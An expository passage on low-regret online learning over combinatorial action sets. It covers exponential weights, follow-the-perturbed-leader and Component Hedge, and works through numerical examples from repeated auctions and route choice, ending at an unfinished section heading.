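# Low-regret algorithms for repeated decisions with combinatorial action sets, and their use in bidding

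## Repeated bidding, large action sets and regret

A low-regret algorithm is a rule for making the same kind of decision many times without a forecast of what comes next. It guarantees that, over the whole run, the decision maker does nearly as well as if they had repeated the single decision that turns out best in hindsight. These algorithms belong to online learning, a field shared by machine learning and game theory, in which data arrive one round at a time and need not follow any statistical law.

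Repeated auctions, like those for advertising space on web pages, are a natural place to use such rules. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) observe in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* that bidders increasingly leave the bidding to software. But textbook algorithms go through the possible bids one at a time, and when several items are sold together, the possible bids become too numerous for any computer to do this.

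### The auction as one bidder sees it

Suppose a bidder enters the same auction every day and must bid before seeing the other bids. The highest bid wins. Under the first-price rule, the winner pays that bid; under the second-price rule, the winner pays the highest losing bid. If the item is worth 10 to the bidder, who bids 8 when the highest rival bid is 6, the bidder gains 2 under the first-price rule and 4 under the second-price rule.

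The best rival bid is the threshold, the number the bidder has to beat. Nothing else about the rivals affects the bidder's payoff. There may be two of them or two thousand, clever or careless, and the day's result still depends only on the bidder's own bid and the threshold. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Learning in Auctions*, build their model of bidding on this fact. With m items on sale at once, each under the second-price rule, the rivals amount to a vector θ = (θ₁, …, θₘ) of thresholds. A bidder who submits the bid vector b wins the set S of items j with bⱼ > θⱼ (ties count as losses, for simplicity) and earns

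u(b, θ) = v(S) − Σ θⱼ, summed over the items j in S,

where v(S) is the value of the bundle S to the bidder. A whole history of competition is then just a sequence θ¹, θ², …, θᵀ.

A bidder for one item under the second-price rule has nothing to learn, because bidding the item's true value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the threshold. Under the first-price rule, the bidder has to bid below value to earn anything, and how far below depends on where the thresholds tend to fall. Learning also matters under the second-price rule when items are substitutes. For example, suppose a traveller needs one hotel room, worth 100, and finds two on auction. Bidding 100 on both against thresholds of 60 and 70 wins two rooms for 130, a loss of 30. Bidding on only one risks getting none. The right choice depends on how the two thresholds vary together, which the traveller can learn only from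 experience.

The model leaves out total budgets and required returns on spending, which real advertisers care about. With either constraint, what a bidder buys today limits what it can buy tomorrow, and Yang and colleagues note that no algorithm can then guarantee low regret against arbitrary rival bids. The guarantees below are for a bidder without such limits.

### Regret against one fixed action

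Write cₜ(a) for the cost of action a in round t, and aₜ for the action that the learner took. The external regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ cₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ cₜ(a).

For payoffs the order flips, so a bidder's regret is the total payoff of the best fixed bid minus the bidder's own total. When the learner randomises, the bounds are on the expected value. "No-regret" means that R(T) grows more slowly than T, so that the gap per round shrinks toward zero. (Some papers, Daskalakis and Syrgkanis's among them, divide by T from the start; multiplying by T recovers the total.)

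For example, an item worth 10 is sold in each of 100 daily first-price auctions with whole-number bids. The threshold is 4 on sixty days and 7 on the other forty. Bidding 5 every day wins sixty auctions at a profit of 5 each, for a total of 300. Bidding 8 every day wins all 100 at a profit of 2 each, for a total of 200. The best fixed bid is therefore 5, and a bidder who made 270 has a regret of 30. A bidder who knew each day's threshold in advance could have made 380 by bidding 5 when it was 4 and 8 when it was 7.

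Regret compares the bidder with the best fixed action rather than the best action of each day, because no learner can be sure of coming close to the latter on an arbitrary sequence. Blum and Mansour prove this in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*. Suppose there are N actions and an opponent knows the probabilities with which the learner will choose among them. Each round, the opponent assigns a cost of 0 to the action the learner is least likely to take and a cost of 1 to all the others. The least likely action has probability at most 1/N, so the learner's expected cost is at least 1 − 1/N per round, or T(1 − 1/N) over T rounds, while the best action of each round costs nothing. With ten possible bids, the learner's expected cost is at least 90% of the maximum possible. A fixed action does well on such a sequence only if it repeatedly has zero cost, and the learner has time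 to notice that pattern. A learner can reach the fixed benchmark, though it is fair to question how much that benchmark is worth when rivals keep changing.

### Linear costs and the offline oracle

Many large decision problems have a structure that the bare list of N actions hides. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, work with the following version, online linear optimisation. Each round the learner picks a vector xₜ from a fixed set X, a cost vector cₜ then appears, and the cost is the inner product xₜ · cₜ. Regret becomes

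R(T) = Σₜ xₜ · cₜ − min over x in X of x · (c₁ + … + c_T).

Their running example is a driver who takes some route from home to work each morning and learns the travel times afterwards. A route is a vector with a 1 for each road it uses and a 0 for each road it avoids, and cₜ lists that day's travel time on every road. X is a combinatorial action set because the number of routes can be exponential in the number of roads, even though each vector has only one entry per road.

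Because of linearity, the best fixed route over a year can be found from the total time on each road, without the daily records. An offline oracle finds the best action for a given total. Kalai and Vempala write this oracle as a function M, where M(c) is the x in X that minimises x · c. For routes, any shortest-path program can serve as the oracle. The oracle solves a one-shot problem with all the data available and does no learning itself.

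This linear form covers a buyer who orders a bundle S before seeing the prices. The buyer pays the sum of the prices in S and receives v(S), so the payoff is linear once the vector for S has an extra entry equal to v(S). The payoff is not linear for a bidder who chooses bids, because raising a bid on an item has no effect until it crosses the threshold and wins the item. An oracle for that problem would have to take the list of past threshold vectors, not their sum, and return the best fixed bid vector.

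### What the opponent knows and what the learner sees

A guarantee that holds for every sequence of costs must specify how the sequence is chosen. An oblivious opponent fixes all the cost vectors before the first round, while an adaptive opponent picks each one after seeing the learner's earlier actions. Rival bidders who adjust to past results are adaptive, so Daskalakis and Syrgkanis let the thresholds depend on the bidder's past bids, but not on the current bid. Even against an adaptive opponent, regret compares the learner's total cost with that of one fixed action on the cost vectors that actually occurred, ignoring how the opponent would have reacted to that action.

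The other thing to settle is what the learner finds out after each round. Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi (2012), in *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish three levels of feedback, and the route problem shows them well. With full feedback the driver hears the delay on every road in the network. With semi-bandit feedback the driver learns the delay on each road of the chosen route and nothing about the rest. With bandit feedback there is only the total travel time. ("Bandit" refers to slot machines, whose players see what the machine they chose paid out and never what the others would have paid.)

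Auctions differ in how much they reveal to bidders. In *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026), the auctioneer reveals every bid after each round, which is full feedback. Bids must lie on the grid 0, 1/K, 2/K, …, 1, so a bidder with a given value has K + 1 actions. A bidder who learns the price only of the items they won is closer to the semi-bandit case. *Learning to Bid in FCR Markets* (2026) recodes bids for frequency containment reserve, the standby capacity that keeps an electricity grid stable, as strings of zeros and ones and runs a semi-bandit algorithm on them.

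Limited feedback can make regret grow faster with the number of rounds, T. For repeated first-price auctions in which the bidder knows the item's value but gets only limited feedback, *A3M* (2026), a paper on strategic bidding, proves that every algorithm has regret of order at least T^(2/3). The usual rate under full feedback is √T. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464 and √T is 100. The rest of this section assumes full feedback.

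### Exponential weights over a list of actions

A learner has to randomise to guarantee low regret, because an opponent can predict the next action of any deterministic rule, including the rule of playing whichever action has done best so far. The opponent can then assign a loss of 1 to the predicted action and 0 to all the others. After T rounds the learner's total loss is T. Blum and Mansour point out that at least one of the N actions was played at most T/N times, so its total loss is at most T/N.

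The standard method is exponential weights, which Freund and Schapire (1997) named Hedge in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. Their motivating example is a gambler who bets on horses by splitting each stake among several friends according to how well the friends have been betting. The learner starts by giving every action i a weight of 1. In each round, it chooses an action with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies the weight of every action i by exp(−η · cₜ(i)), where cₜ(i) is the action's cost in that round and η is a small positive learning rate. After t rounds, the weight of an action is exp(−η × its total cost). With η = 0.1 and two actions with total costs of 30 and 40, the weights are in the ratio e to 1, and the learner chooses the one with the lower total cost about 73% of the time.

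The proof that this works is short. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, follows the sum W of all the weights, which begins at N. Costs lie between 0 and 1. If the learner's expected cost in some round is ℓ, then that round shrinks W at least by the factor exp(−ηℓ + η²), because e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x² for x ≥ 0. So high costs for the learner drag W down. But W can never fall below the weight of the single best action, which is exp(−η · L*) if L* is that action's total cost. Writing L for the learner's total expected cost, the two facts together give

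−η · L* ≤ ln N − η · L + η² · T, and hence L − L* ≤ ηT + (ln N)/η.

A large η makes the learner jumpy and inflates the first term; a small η makes it slow to abandon bad actions and inflates the second. The choice η = √(ln N / T) balances them, and

R(T) ≤ 2√(T ln N).

Freund and Schapire's own version of the bound is √(2T ln N) + ln N, and they show that in general no algorithm can improve the square-root term by more than a constant factor. The learner need not know T in advance. It can guess a horizon and double the guess each time that many rounds have passed, which increases the bound by only a constant factor.

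The bound also shows why the benchmark has to be a fixed action. Suppose a learner ran Hedge with every possible sequence of T actions treated as a single action. There are Nᵀ sequences, and the logarithm of that number is T ln N, so the bound becomes 2T√(ln N). For any N of 2 or more, this exceeds the largest possible total loss.

### Thirty items

Now suppose the bidder can choose any bundle from 30 different items. Each item is either included or not, so there are 2³⁰ possible bundles, about 1.07 billion. The number of bundles affects the regret of exponential weights very differently from its running time.

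The first is regret, which depends on N only through ln N. For N = 2³⁰, ln N is about 20.8. Over 10,000 rounds the regret bound is roughly 912, compared with 167 for a learner with just two actions, so having half a billion times as many actions raises the bound by a factor of about five and a half. These figures assume that each round's cost lies between 0 and 1, and the regret scales up if costs span a wider range. For a bidder who takes part once a day, the guarantee is still rather weak after the first year, when the bound is about 174 out of a possible 365. It is more useful over many rounds, which accumulate quickly in online advertising.

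Hedge also needs a lot of memory and computing time, because it stores one weight per action and updates every weight each round. With 30 items there are 2³⁰ bundles, and at eight bytes each their weights fill about 8.6 gigabytes. A good machine can hold that many weights but could hardly update them all between one advertising auction and the next. Each further item doubles the number of bundles. At 60 items there are more than a billion billion, and no machine can store the weights, although the regret bound is only √2 times as large as with 30 items. The problem is worse for bids. With eleven permitted bids on each of 30 items, there are 11³⁰ bid vectors, a number with 32 digits.

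So learning among exponentially many actions requires only a modest amount of information, and the obstacle is the computation needed to go through them all. Yet people routinely find the best of exponentially many routes without listing them. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) ask, in general, whether a learner with an oracle for the offline problem can achieve low regret over N actions in time polynomial in log N.

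An optimization oracle makes learning efficient when the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A sample of size proportional to log N is enough, and one oracle call on the sample finds a good action. This efficiency does not extend in general to arbitrary sequences. Hazan and Koren construct costs for which any learner, even one whose oracle answers instantly, needs time of order √N (up to logarithmic factors) before its regret drops below T/2. They also give an algorithm that matches this bound, with regret of order N^(1/4) · √T. This is faster than a running time of order N, but with m items and N = 2ᵐ actions, √N is 2^(m/2), so the oracle in effect only halves the number of items. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret bound becomes meaningful after about 33,000 rounds with 30 items and about a billion rounds with 60.

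The lower bound relies on costs with no structure for the learner to exploit, whereas routes and bundles have plenty of structure. It is therefore still unsettled when a fast solver for the one-shot problem yields a fast low-regret learner, and for which bidding problems it does.

The statistician James Hannan published the first no-regret procedure in 1957, and it already used random noise to keep the learner from being predictable. Kalai and Vempala later arrived at follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds noise to the past totals and plays the best action against the result. They describe it as very much like Hannan's method and thank the game theorist Sergiu Hart for pointing them to his work. They added the observation that for linear costs the noise can go on the components, with one random number per road instead of one per route, after which a single call to the oracle picks the action.

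## Running follow-the-perturbed-leader

Follow-the-perturbed-leader (FPL) needs only a solver for the one-shot problem and random numbers. Kalai and Vempala prove that its expected regret is at most of order √T when costs are linear, with a bound that does not depend explicitly on the number of actions. Their proof also shows how much noise to add, which is the main choice the learner makes.

### The procedure

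The route problem already has the first two ingredients. Its actions are written as vectors with one entry per road, and its oracle M is a shortest-path program. The learner then fixes a small number ε. The noise on each road will lie between 0 and 1/ε, so a smaller ε means more noise.

In every round t, the driver then

1. draws a random number for each road, uniformly between 0 and 1/ε, which gives a noise vector pₜ;
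2. adds the noise to the totals so far, Cₜ₋₁ = c₁ + … + cₜ₋₁, and takes the route M(Cₜ₋₁ + pₜ);
3. learns the day's travel times on all roads and adds them to the totals, without the noise.

The driver stores one total per road and calls the solver once a day. Kandasamy and Zhang (2024) show in their lecture notes, *FTPL Laplace perturbation, Intro game theory*, that the time per round is roughly proportional to the number of roads rather than the number of routes. Hazan notes that the set of actions also need not be convex. Half of one route plus half of another is not a route, but this doesn't matter because the driver only plays routes that the solver returns.

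The same loop works when some actions are unavailable on some days, for instance because of road closures. In *Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses* (2026), the oracle minimises over the actions available that day.

### Why the leader needs noise

Without noise, the driver would take whichever route has the lowest total so far, a rule called follow the leader. This rule is optimal when each round's payoffs are independent draws from one fixed distribution (Hartline 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*), but it can fail completely on an arbitrary sequence. In Kalai and Vempala's example, two actions have costs (0, ½) in round 1, and after that the costs alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

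| Round | Totals before the round | Leader | Costs in the round | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and ½ | action 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and ½ | action 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 1½ | action 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 1½ | action 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The leader changes every round, and each new leader has a high loss in the next round. Over 10,000 rounds, follow the leader has a total loss of about 10,000, while either fixed action has a total loss of about 5,000, so the regret is about 5,000.

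If the learner instead adds noise of up to about 71 to each total, the amount recommended in the theorem below for this case, a lead of half a unit hardly matters. The learner picks the current leader with probability about 0.507, so its expected cost over the 10,000 rounds is about 5,070. The regret falls from 5,000 to about 71.

On a slightly different sequence, however, noise increases regret. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) describes an experiment in which the losses in round 1 are (1, 0) and the same alternation follows. Action 2 then takes a lead of one unit and never loses it, so follow the leader has a regret of only ½. Exponential weights with any fixed, finite learning rate has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. So does FPL with a fixed ε, whose regret here grows by about ε/2 per round, or again about 71 over 10,000 rounds. Because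 the learner cannot know beforehand which of the two sequences is coming, a regret of 71 on both is much better than risking 5,000 on one of them.

### The bound and its proof

The regret bound depends on the problem through three numbers:

- D is the largest distance between two actions, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.
- R is the most that any action can cost in one round. (This assumes that costs are never negative. If they can be, R should cover the whole range from the lowest cost to the highest.)
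- A is the largest possible sum of the entries of a cost vector, taking absolute values.

They only have to hold for actions that a sensible oracle might return, so the driver can ignore routes that visit the same junction twice. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is that, for every fixed sequence of costs, the expected regret of FPL over T rounds is at most

εRAT + D/ε.

The proof compares the real learner with an impossible one, who sees the costs of each round before choosing.

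Start with no noise at all. The impossible learner plays M(Cₜ) in round t, the action that will be in the lead once the round is over. Let Lₜ be the total cost of the best fixed action over the first t rounds. Then

Lₜ = M(Cₜ) · Cₜ = M(Cₜ) · Cₜ₋₁ + M(Cₜ) · cₜ ≥ Lₜ₋₁ + M(Cₜ) · cₜ,

because no action has a total below Lₜ₋₁ over the first t − 1 rounds. So the impossible learner pays at most Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁ in round t. Adding this up over all the rounds gives at most L_T, the cost of the best fixed action. In other words, being the leader has no regret, even though following the leader can have a great deal. It can even beat the benchmark. In a four-round example of Hartline's, it earns 2.7 where the best fixed action earns 2.0.

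Now give the impossible learner some noise. For a fixed sequence of costs, the expected cost of a round depends only on how that round's noise is distributed, and not on whether the noise is new. The proof can therefore pretend that the learner draws a single vector p at the start and keeps it. This has the same effect as adding p to the costs of round 1. Applying the previous result to these altered costs gives

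Σₜ M(Cₜ + p) · cₜ + M(C₁ + p) · p ≤ M(C_T + p) · (C_T + p) ≤ M(C_T) · (C_T + p).

The last inequality holds because M(C_T + p) is the cheapest action against C_T + p, so M(C_T) can't do better against that total. Moving the noise term to the right-hand side leaves

Σₜ M(Cₜ + p) · cₜ ≤ L_T + (M(C_T) − M(C₁ + p)) · p ≤ L_T + D/ε,

since the two actions differ by at most D in all and no entry of p is above 1/ε. This is the D/ε in the theorem. Mohri, in *Follow-The-Perturbed Leader*, calls this intermediate strategy "be the perturbed leader".

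The remaining gap is between the impossible learner, who uses Cₜ + p, and the real one, who uses Cₜ₋₁ + p. Each of these sums is a uniformly random point in a cube with side length 1/ε, and the two cubes differ only by a shift of cₜ. A random point in the real learner's cube lies outside the other cube only if, for some road i, its coordinate is within cₜ(i) of the bottom of its range, which happens with probability at most ε · cₜ(i). Summing over the roads shows that the cubes overlap in all but at most a fraction ε|cₜ| of their volume, where |cₜ| is the sum of cₜ(i) over all roads. For example, if the noise goes up to 100 and there are two roads that take 0.5 and 0.8, the overlap is at least 98.7%.

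Where the cubes overlap, both learners are equally likely to land on any given point and make the same choice there. Elsewhere, the real learner's loss is at most R higher. Not seeing cₜ in advance therefore adds at most εRA to its loss per round, or εRAT over the whole run, which completes the proof.

More noise makes the cubes bigger, so a single day's costs matter less, but it also makes the algorithm more likely to choose a bad action over a good one. The two terms balance at ε = √(D/(RAT)), where the bound is 2√(DRAT).

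### A network with ten billion routes

For example, a driver might make a million trips on a journey with ten stages, choosing one of ten parallel roads in each stage. There are 100 roads and 10¹⁰ routes, and each road takes between 0 and 1 units of time.

Two routes with no road in common differ in 20 entries, so D = 20. A trip takes at most R = 10, and the times on all the roads add up to at most A = 100. This gives

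ε = √(20 / (10 × 100 × 10⁶)) ≈ 0.00014.

The noise on each road therefore ranges up to about 7,071, and the regret is at most about 283,000, or 0.28 per trip, which is a useful guarantee for a journey that could take up to 10 units. The driver keeps 100 running totals, whereas exponential weights would need ten billion weights.

Noise of up to 7,071 is small next to a total that may reach a million, but it is much larger than the early totals. After 1,000 trips no road's total is above 1,000, and the driver is still choosing almost at random. Suppose that one road in some stage always takes 0.4 and the other nine always take 0.5. The good road gains 0.1 per trip, so its lead exceeds the largest possible noise only after about 70,700 trips. The driver picks it one time in ten at first, and about 59% of the time on average over those trips. The mistakes add about 2,900 units to the driver's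 total in that stage. If all ten stages were like this, the regret would be about 29,000, a tenth of the bound. The bound is larger because it also has to hold for much harder sequences.

A badly chosen noise scale can make the bound much worse. If the noise is ten times too large, the D/ε term grows tenfold and the other term shrinks tenfold, so the bound rises to about 1.43 million, five times what it was. Noise that is ten times too small gives the same bound. Being off by a factor of two raises the bound by only 25%.

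Mixing up units is an easy way to get the scale badly wrong. If the driver calculates the noise for times in minutes but records the times in seconds, the noise is 60 times too small. The bound is then about 8.5 million minutes. The worst possible total for a million trips is 10 million minutes, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

### Exponential noise

Kalai and Vempala's second algorithm, FPL*, replaces the uniform noise with exponential noise. The learner draws a number from the exponential distribution with mean 1/ε for each road, then gives it a plus or minus sign at random. When actions and costs have no negative entries, a suitable ε gives an expected regret of at most

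4√(L* · AD(1 + ln n)) + 4AD(1 + ln n),

where L* is the total cost of the best fixed action and n is the number of components (here, roads). T does not appear. If the best action costs very little over the whole run, so does the regret, however long the run lasts.

The reason is easiest to see with a plain list of actions. Suppose the learner subtracts exponential noise from each action's total loss. An action leads if its noise exceeds some value v, which depends on all the actions' totals and the other actions' noise. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so once the noise is known to exceed v, the excess has the same distribution whatever v is. If the leader now incurs a loss of c, it keeps its lead with probability at least e^(−εc), which is at least 1 − εc. The expected number of changes in the lead is therefore at most ε times the learner's own expected loss. The bound for uniform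 noise instead depends on the losses on every road, including those the driver never takes.

In the ten-stage network, the regret bound for FPL* is smaller than the one for uniform noise only if the best route totals less than about 316,000 over the million trips, or 0.32 per trip out of a possible 10. Ordinary travel times are unlikely to be that low. If the best route averages 5 per trip, the FPL* bound is about 990,000, compared with 283,000 for uniform noise. The FPL* bound can be the smaller one if the totals count rare events, such as breakdowns or lost data packets, instead of travel time. If the best route has 10,000 of these in a million trips, the FPL* bound is about 87,000.

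Exponential noise can also give a better bound when costs are not small. With signed exponential noise, Kandasamy and Zhang get a regret of at most 3m√(mT(1 + ln n)) for routes of at most m roads, or about 225,000 here. The bound is better because, as they observe, only the costs on a route's own roads can push it out of the lead, so the stability of the choice depends on that route's 10 roads rather than on all 100. The next section covers methods with tighter bounds.

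Exponential noise can make a road's total negative, especially in the early rounds. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard shortest-path method, does not work with negative weights. If the network contains a loop whose total weight is negative, there is no shortest path, because each trip round the loop lowers the path's total. Kalai and Vempala remark that their proof would also go through without the random signs, using noise that only lowers the totals, and *Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses* uses noise of that form, but this makes the weights negative even more often.

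To fix this, they add a large pretend cost to every road before the first round, so that the totals very probably stay above zero, and they state that the effect on the regret is not too large. In the ten-stage network the addition has no effect, since every route has exactly ten roads and so rises by the same amount. That network doesn't need the fix in any case, because it has no loops. The uniform version avoids the problem because its noise is never negative.

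### When the number of rounds is unknown

The best ε depends on the number of rounds T, which a driver or bidder may not know in advance. The learner can guess T and double the guess whenever play exceeds it, which works much as it does for exponential weights. A smoother method, which goes back to Hannan, increases the noise over time. In round t, the learner draws each noise term uniformly between 0 and √t/ε.

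The proof needs only small changes. The impossible learner now pays for the noise as it grows, and the increases √t − √(t−1) add up to √T, so that the total for noise is at most D√T/ε. The cubes in round t have sides of length √t/ε and overlap in all but a fraction εA/√t. As the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T, the regret after any number of rounds T is at most

2εRA√T + D√T/ε.

With ε = √(D/(2RA)), this bound is 2√(2DRAT), which is √2 times the bound for a known T. In the road network, ε is 0.1 and the noise ranges up to 10√t, which is 100 after a hundred trips and 10,000 after a million. After a million trips, the regret bound is 400,000 instead of 283,000, but the guarantee holds after every trip and the early trips are much less random.

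For a list of N actions, Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, let the noise grow with the square root of the lowest total cost of any action so far. The main term of the regret is then 2√(2L* ln N), and the learner doesn't need to know T or L* beforehand. Their analysis extends to combinatorial action sets, but the regret grows by a factor of √n.

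### Calling the solver less often

A million trips require a million calls to the solver. This is manageable for shortest paths, but some solvers are slow, and sometimes changing the action takes a lot of resources. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a binary search tree, a data structure that finds items fastest when the popular ones are near the top. Finding the best tree for n items takes time of order n², which is far too long to spend preparing for a single lookup.

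Their lazy version of FPL works because the noise in different rounds need not be independent. At the start, the driver picks a random starting point on the number line for each road and places marks from there at intervals of 1/ε. In each round, the driver rounds every road's total up to its next mark and gives the rounded totals to the solver. Because the starting point is random, the amount added by rounding is uniform between 0 and 1/ε, as the noise is in ordinary FPL. On any fixed sequence of costs, each round therefore has the same expected cost as in ordinary FPL.

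But the rounded totals don't change until some road's total passes a mark, and until then the driver can keep the same route without calling the solver. The probability that a total passes a mark in any given round is at most εA. In the ten-stage network, the expected number of calls is about 14,000 instead of a million. A direct count gives about the same number. The marks are 7,071 apart, so a road with a total of a million passes about 141 of them, and 100 such roads pass about 14,100.

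For a search tree with 100 items and 100 million lookups, the lazy method rebuilds the tree about 100,000 times. The regret bound is 20 million comparisons, or 0.2 per lookup.

Ordinary FPL changes its action far more often than the costs justify. Devroye, Lugosi and Neu (2013), in *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation*, give an example with two actions that both cost nothing in every round. With new noise each time, the learner switches between them in about half of all rounds. Their method instead adds a small random step to the old noise in each round, so the noise follows a random walk. In this example the learner then switches only when the difference between two random walks crosses zero, which happens on the order of √T times. The size of the noise also grows like √t automatically, so the learner doesn't need to know T. For the road network, their regret bound is about 493,000. The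 method reduces route changes but not computation, because the noise changes every day and the driver has to call the solver again to see whether the route should change.

### Opponents who react

So far we have assumed an oblivious opponent, who fixes all the costs in advance. This is why we could analyze the algorithm as if it used the same noise vector in every round. Actually reusing the noise is risky if the opponent can react to the learner's actions. Each action reveals something about the noise, and an opponent who has worked it out can predict every later action. The learner is then no better off than one who follows a deterministic rule.

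The lazy version has this weakness, and no cleverer version can repair it. Altschuler and Talwar (2018), in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*, give a very simple proof. There are two actions, and in every round after the first the opponent charges 1 for the action that the learner has just played and 0 for the other. The learner then pays 1 in every round except when it switches. If it switches at most S times, it pays at least T − 1 − S in total, while the better of the two actions costs at most (T − 1)/2. The regret is at least

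(T − 1)/2 − S.

Over a million rounds of this, the lazy version's marks are about 707 apart and the two actions' costs add up to less than a million, so the totals pass at most 1,416 marks and the learner switches at most that many times. Its regret is more than 498,000. With new noise in every round, the expected regret against the same opponent is at most about 2,830.

Drawing new noise each round works because the learner's past actions then reveal nothing about the next one. The learner's choice in round t depends on past costs, which the opponent already knows, and on noise that has not yet been drawn. Hutter and Poland use this to prove that every such bound on the expected cost against oblivious opponents also holds against adaptive ones, provided the learner draws independent noise in each round. *Relax and Localize* (2012) proves its bounds against adaptive opponents directly. Its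 version of FPL also draws new noise each round, but the noise stands in for the costs of the remaining rounds, so its spread shrinks in proportion to √(T − t).

Even against an oblivious opponent, a learner who reuses the noise depends a good deal on luck. On the two-action sequence from the beginning of this section, the noise doesn't help if the two draws are within half a unit of each other, because the leading action still changes every round. Altschuler and Talwar show that with exponential noise this happens with probability of order at least 1/√T. For a million rounds and noise with a mean of 1,000, the probability is at least 1 in 4,000, and the regret in such a run is about 500,000. The theorem bounds only the average regret over all runs, which is still low, but someone who will play only once might care about the bad run.

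Independent draws mostly remove this risk, since good and bad luck cancel out over the rounds. Hutter and Poland estimate that a learner with an expected total loss of 500,000 has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing that figure by more than 3,900. Altschuler and Talwar construct variants of FPL that keep both the regret and the number of switches low with high probability, though only against oblivious opponents.

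A bidder whose rivals watch the results and adjust should therefore draw new noise and call the solver once for every auction. The lazy version suits a bidder whose bids don't affect what rivals do next, which is more plausible for a small buyer in a large market than for one of three regular competitors. Hutter and Poland's argument also requires the learner to see the full cost vector after each round. If the bidder sees only the results of its own bids, its record of past costs depends on its past noise, and extending the guarantee from oblivious to adaptive opponents needs a separate proof.

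## Choosing between noise, exponential weights and gradient steps

For a million trips through the ten-stage network, Kalai and Vempala's bound on the regret of FPL is about 283,000 units of travel time. Exponential weights (Hedge) over the ten billion routes has a bound of about 34,000, using the sharpest standard form, √(T ln N / 2) times the cost range of 10. When the actions are routes, Hedge can run without storing a weight for each one. Other methods keep one probability per road and update it with a kind of gradient step. If the driver has full feedback and an exact solver, the choice depends on what else the driver can compute and on how much of the gap between the two bounds reflects a difference in actual regret.

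### Exponential weights without the list

A route's cost is the sum of its roads' costs, so Hedge's weight for the route, exp(−η × the route's total cost), is the product of one factor per road, w = exp(−η × the road's total cost). *Path Kernels and Multiplicative Updates* (Takimoto and Warmuth, 2003) uses this product form to run multiplicative updates efficiently on a network.

Let Z(v) be the summed weight of all routes from junction v to the destination. Then Z is 1 at the destination, and at any other junction

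Z(v) = Σ w(e) · Z(u), summed over the roads e that lead from v to some junction u.

The driver computes these numbers backwards from the destination before setting off. At junction v, the driver takes road e to junction u with probability w(e) · Z(u) / Z(v). When these probabilities are multiplied along a route, every Z cancels except the first and the last. This leaves the product of the route's road weights divided by Z(start), which is the probability that Hedge gives to the route.

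Suppose a driver can go from a to c directly or through b. The road from a to b has weight 1/3, and the other two have weight 1. Then Z(c) = 1, Z(b) = 1 and Z(a) = 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, so the driver takes the direct road with probability 3/4.

The calculation takes about one multiplication and one addition per road, or 100 of each in the ten-stage network. The network must have no loops, so that the junctions can be processed in order.

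The same recursion finds the shortest path if we replace the sum with a minimum and the products with sums. But a fast way to minimise doesn't always come with a fast way to sum. For example, the Hungarian method quickly finds the cheapest assignment of workers to tasks, but the summed weight of all assignments is the permanent of a matrix, which probably has no efficient exact algorithm. In *Hedging Structured Concepts*, Koolen, Warmuth and Kivinen suggest approximate random sampling for that case and list exact methods for paths, spanning trees and sets of k items out of n.

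### Keeping one probability per road

The driver's expected cost depends only on how likely the driver is to use each road. We can therefore work with a vector x of 100 such probabilities, as long as some random choice of route produces it. Such vectors form the convex hull of the routes, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

Koolen and colleagues' method, Component Hedge, keeps a point x in this hull. After each trip the driver

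1. multiplies the entry for each road by exp(−η × the day's cost on that road);
2. moves to the nearest point of the hull, because the new vector usually lies outside it;
3. writes that point as a weighted average of routes and draws the next route with those weights.

The distance in step 2 is relative entropy, Σ (x ln(x/y) + y − x) over the roads, where y is the vector from step 1. In the ten-stage network, the step only rescales the ten probabilities in each stage so that they add up to 1. In other networks, it is a convex optimisation problem with flow constraints, which require that one unit leaves the start and that as much enters each junction as leaves it. If the network has loops, a flow may include traffic that goes round them, which the driver can discard without raising the cost.

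The regret bound comes from tracking the relative entropy between the best fixed route and x. Koolen and colleagues show that in every round

(1 − e^(−η)) · (expected cost) ≤ (fall in the relative entropy) + η · (cost of the best route).

Projection never makes this worse, because it brings x no further from any route in the hull. Summed over all rounds, the falls can't exceed the relative entropy at the start. If every action uses m of the n components and x starts at m/n everywhere, that is m ln(n/m), and a suitable η gives a regret of at most

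√(2L* · m ln(n/m)) + m ln(n/m),

where L* is again the total cost of the best fixed action. In the road network m ln(n/m) is about 23. The best route can't cost more than 10 million, so the regret is at most about 21,500. If the best route averages 5 per trip, the bound drops to about 15,200, compared with 990,000 for Kalai and Vempala's FPL*.

Component Hedge and ordinary Hedge are generally different algorithms. In the three-road example, suppose both routes start with probability 1/2 and a day's costs multiply the weight of the road from a to b by 1/3. The next day, Hedge takes the route through b with probability 1/4. Component Hedge takes it with probability 1/3, because the other road on that route had no cost and its unchanged weight keeps the route's probability higher.

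Audibert and colleagues treat Component Hedge as one case of mirror descent, which also allows other distances. With Euclidean distance, step 1 is a gradient step that subtracts η times the cost vector from x. The regret is then at most the distance from the starting point to the best route, times the greatest length of a cost vector, times √T. For the road network, this bound is 3 × 10 × 1,000 = 30,000. The bound falls to 15,000 if the analysis ignores costs shared by all ten roads in a stage, since the projection cancels them.

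The drawback is computing time. In a complete network with k junctions, Dijkstra's algorithm takes time of order k², while Koolen and colleagues' method for step 3 alone takes time of order k⁴. *Importance Weighting Without Importance Weights* (Neu and Bartók, 2015) cites a mirror-descent implementation whose running time grows like n⁶, which is 10¹² for n = 100 components. Some hulls also have no short list of constraints. Adding extra variables can sometimes produce one, and *Online Learning of Combinatorial Objects via Extended Formulation* (2016) applies this approach to online learning.

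### Gradient steps that only need the solver
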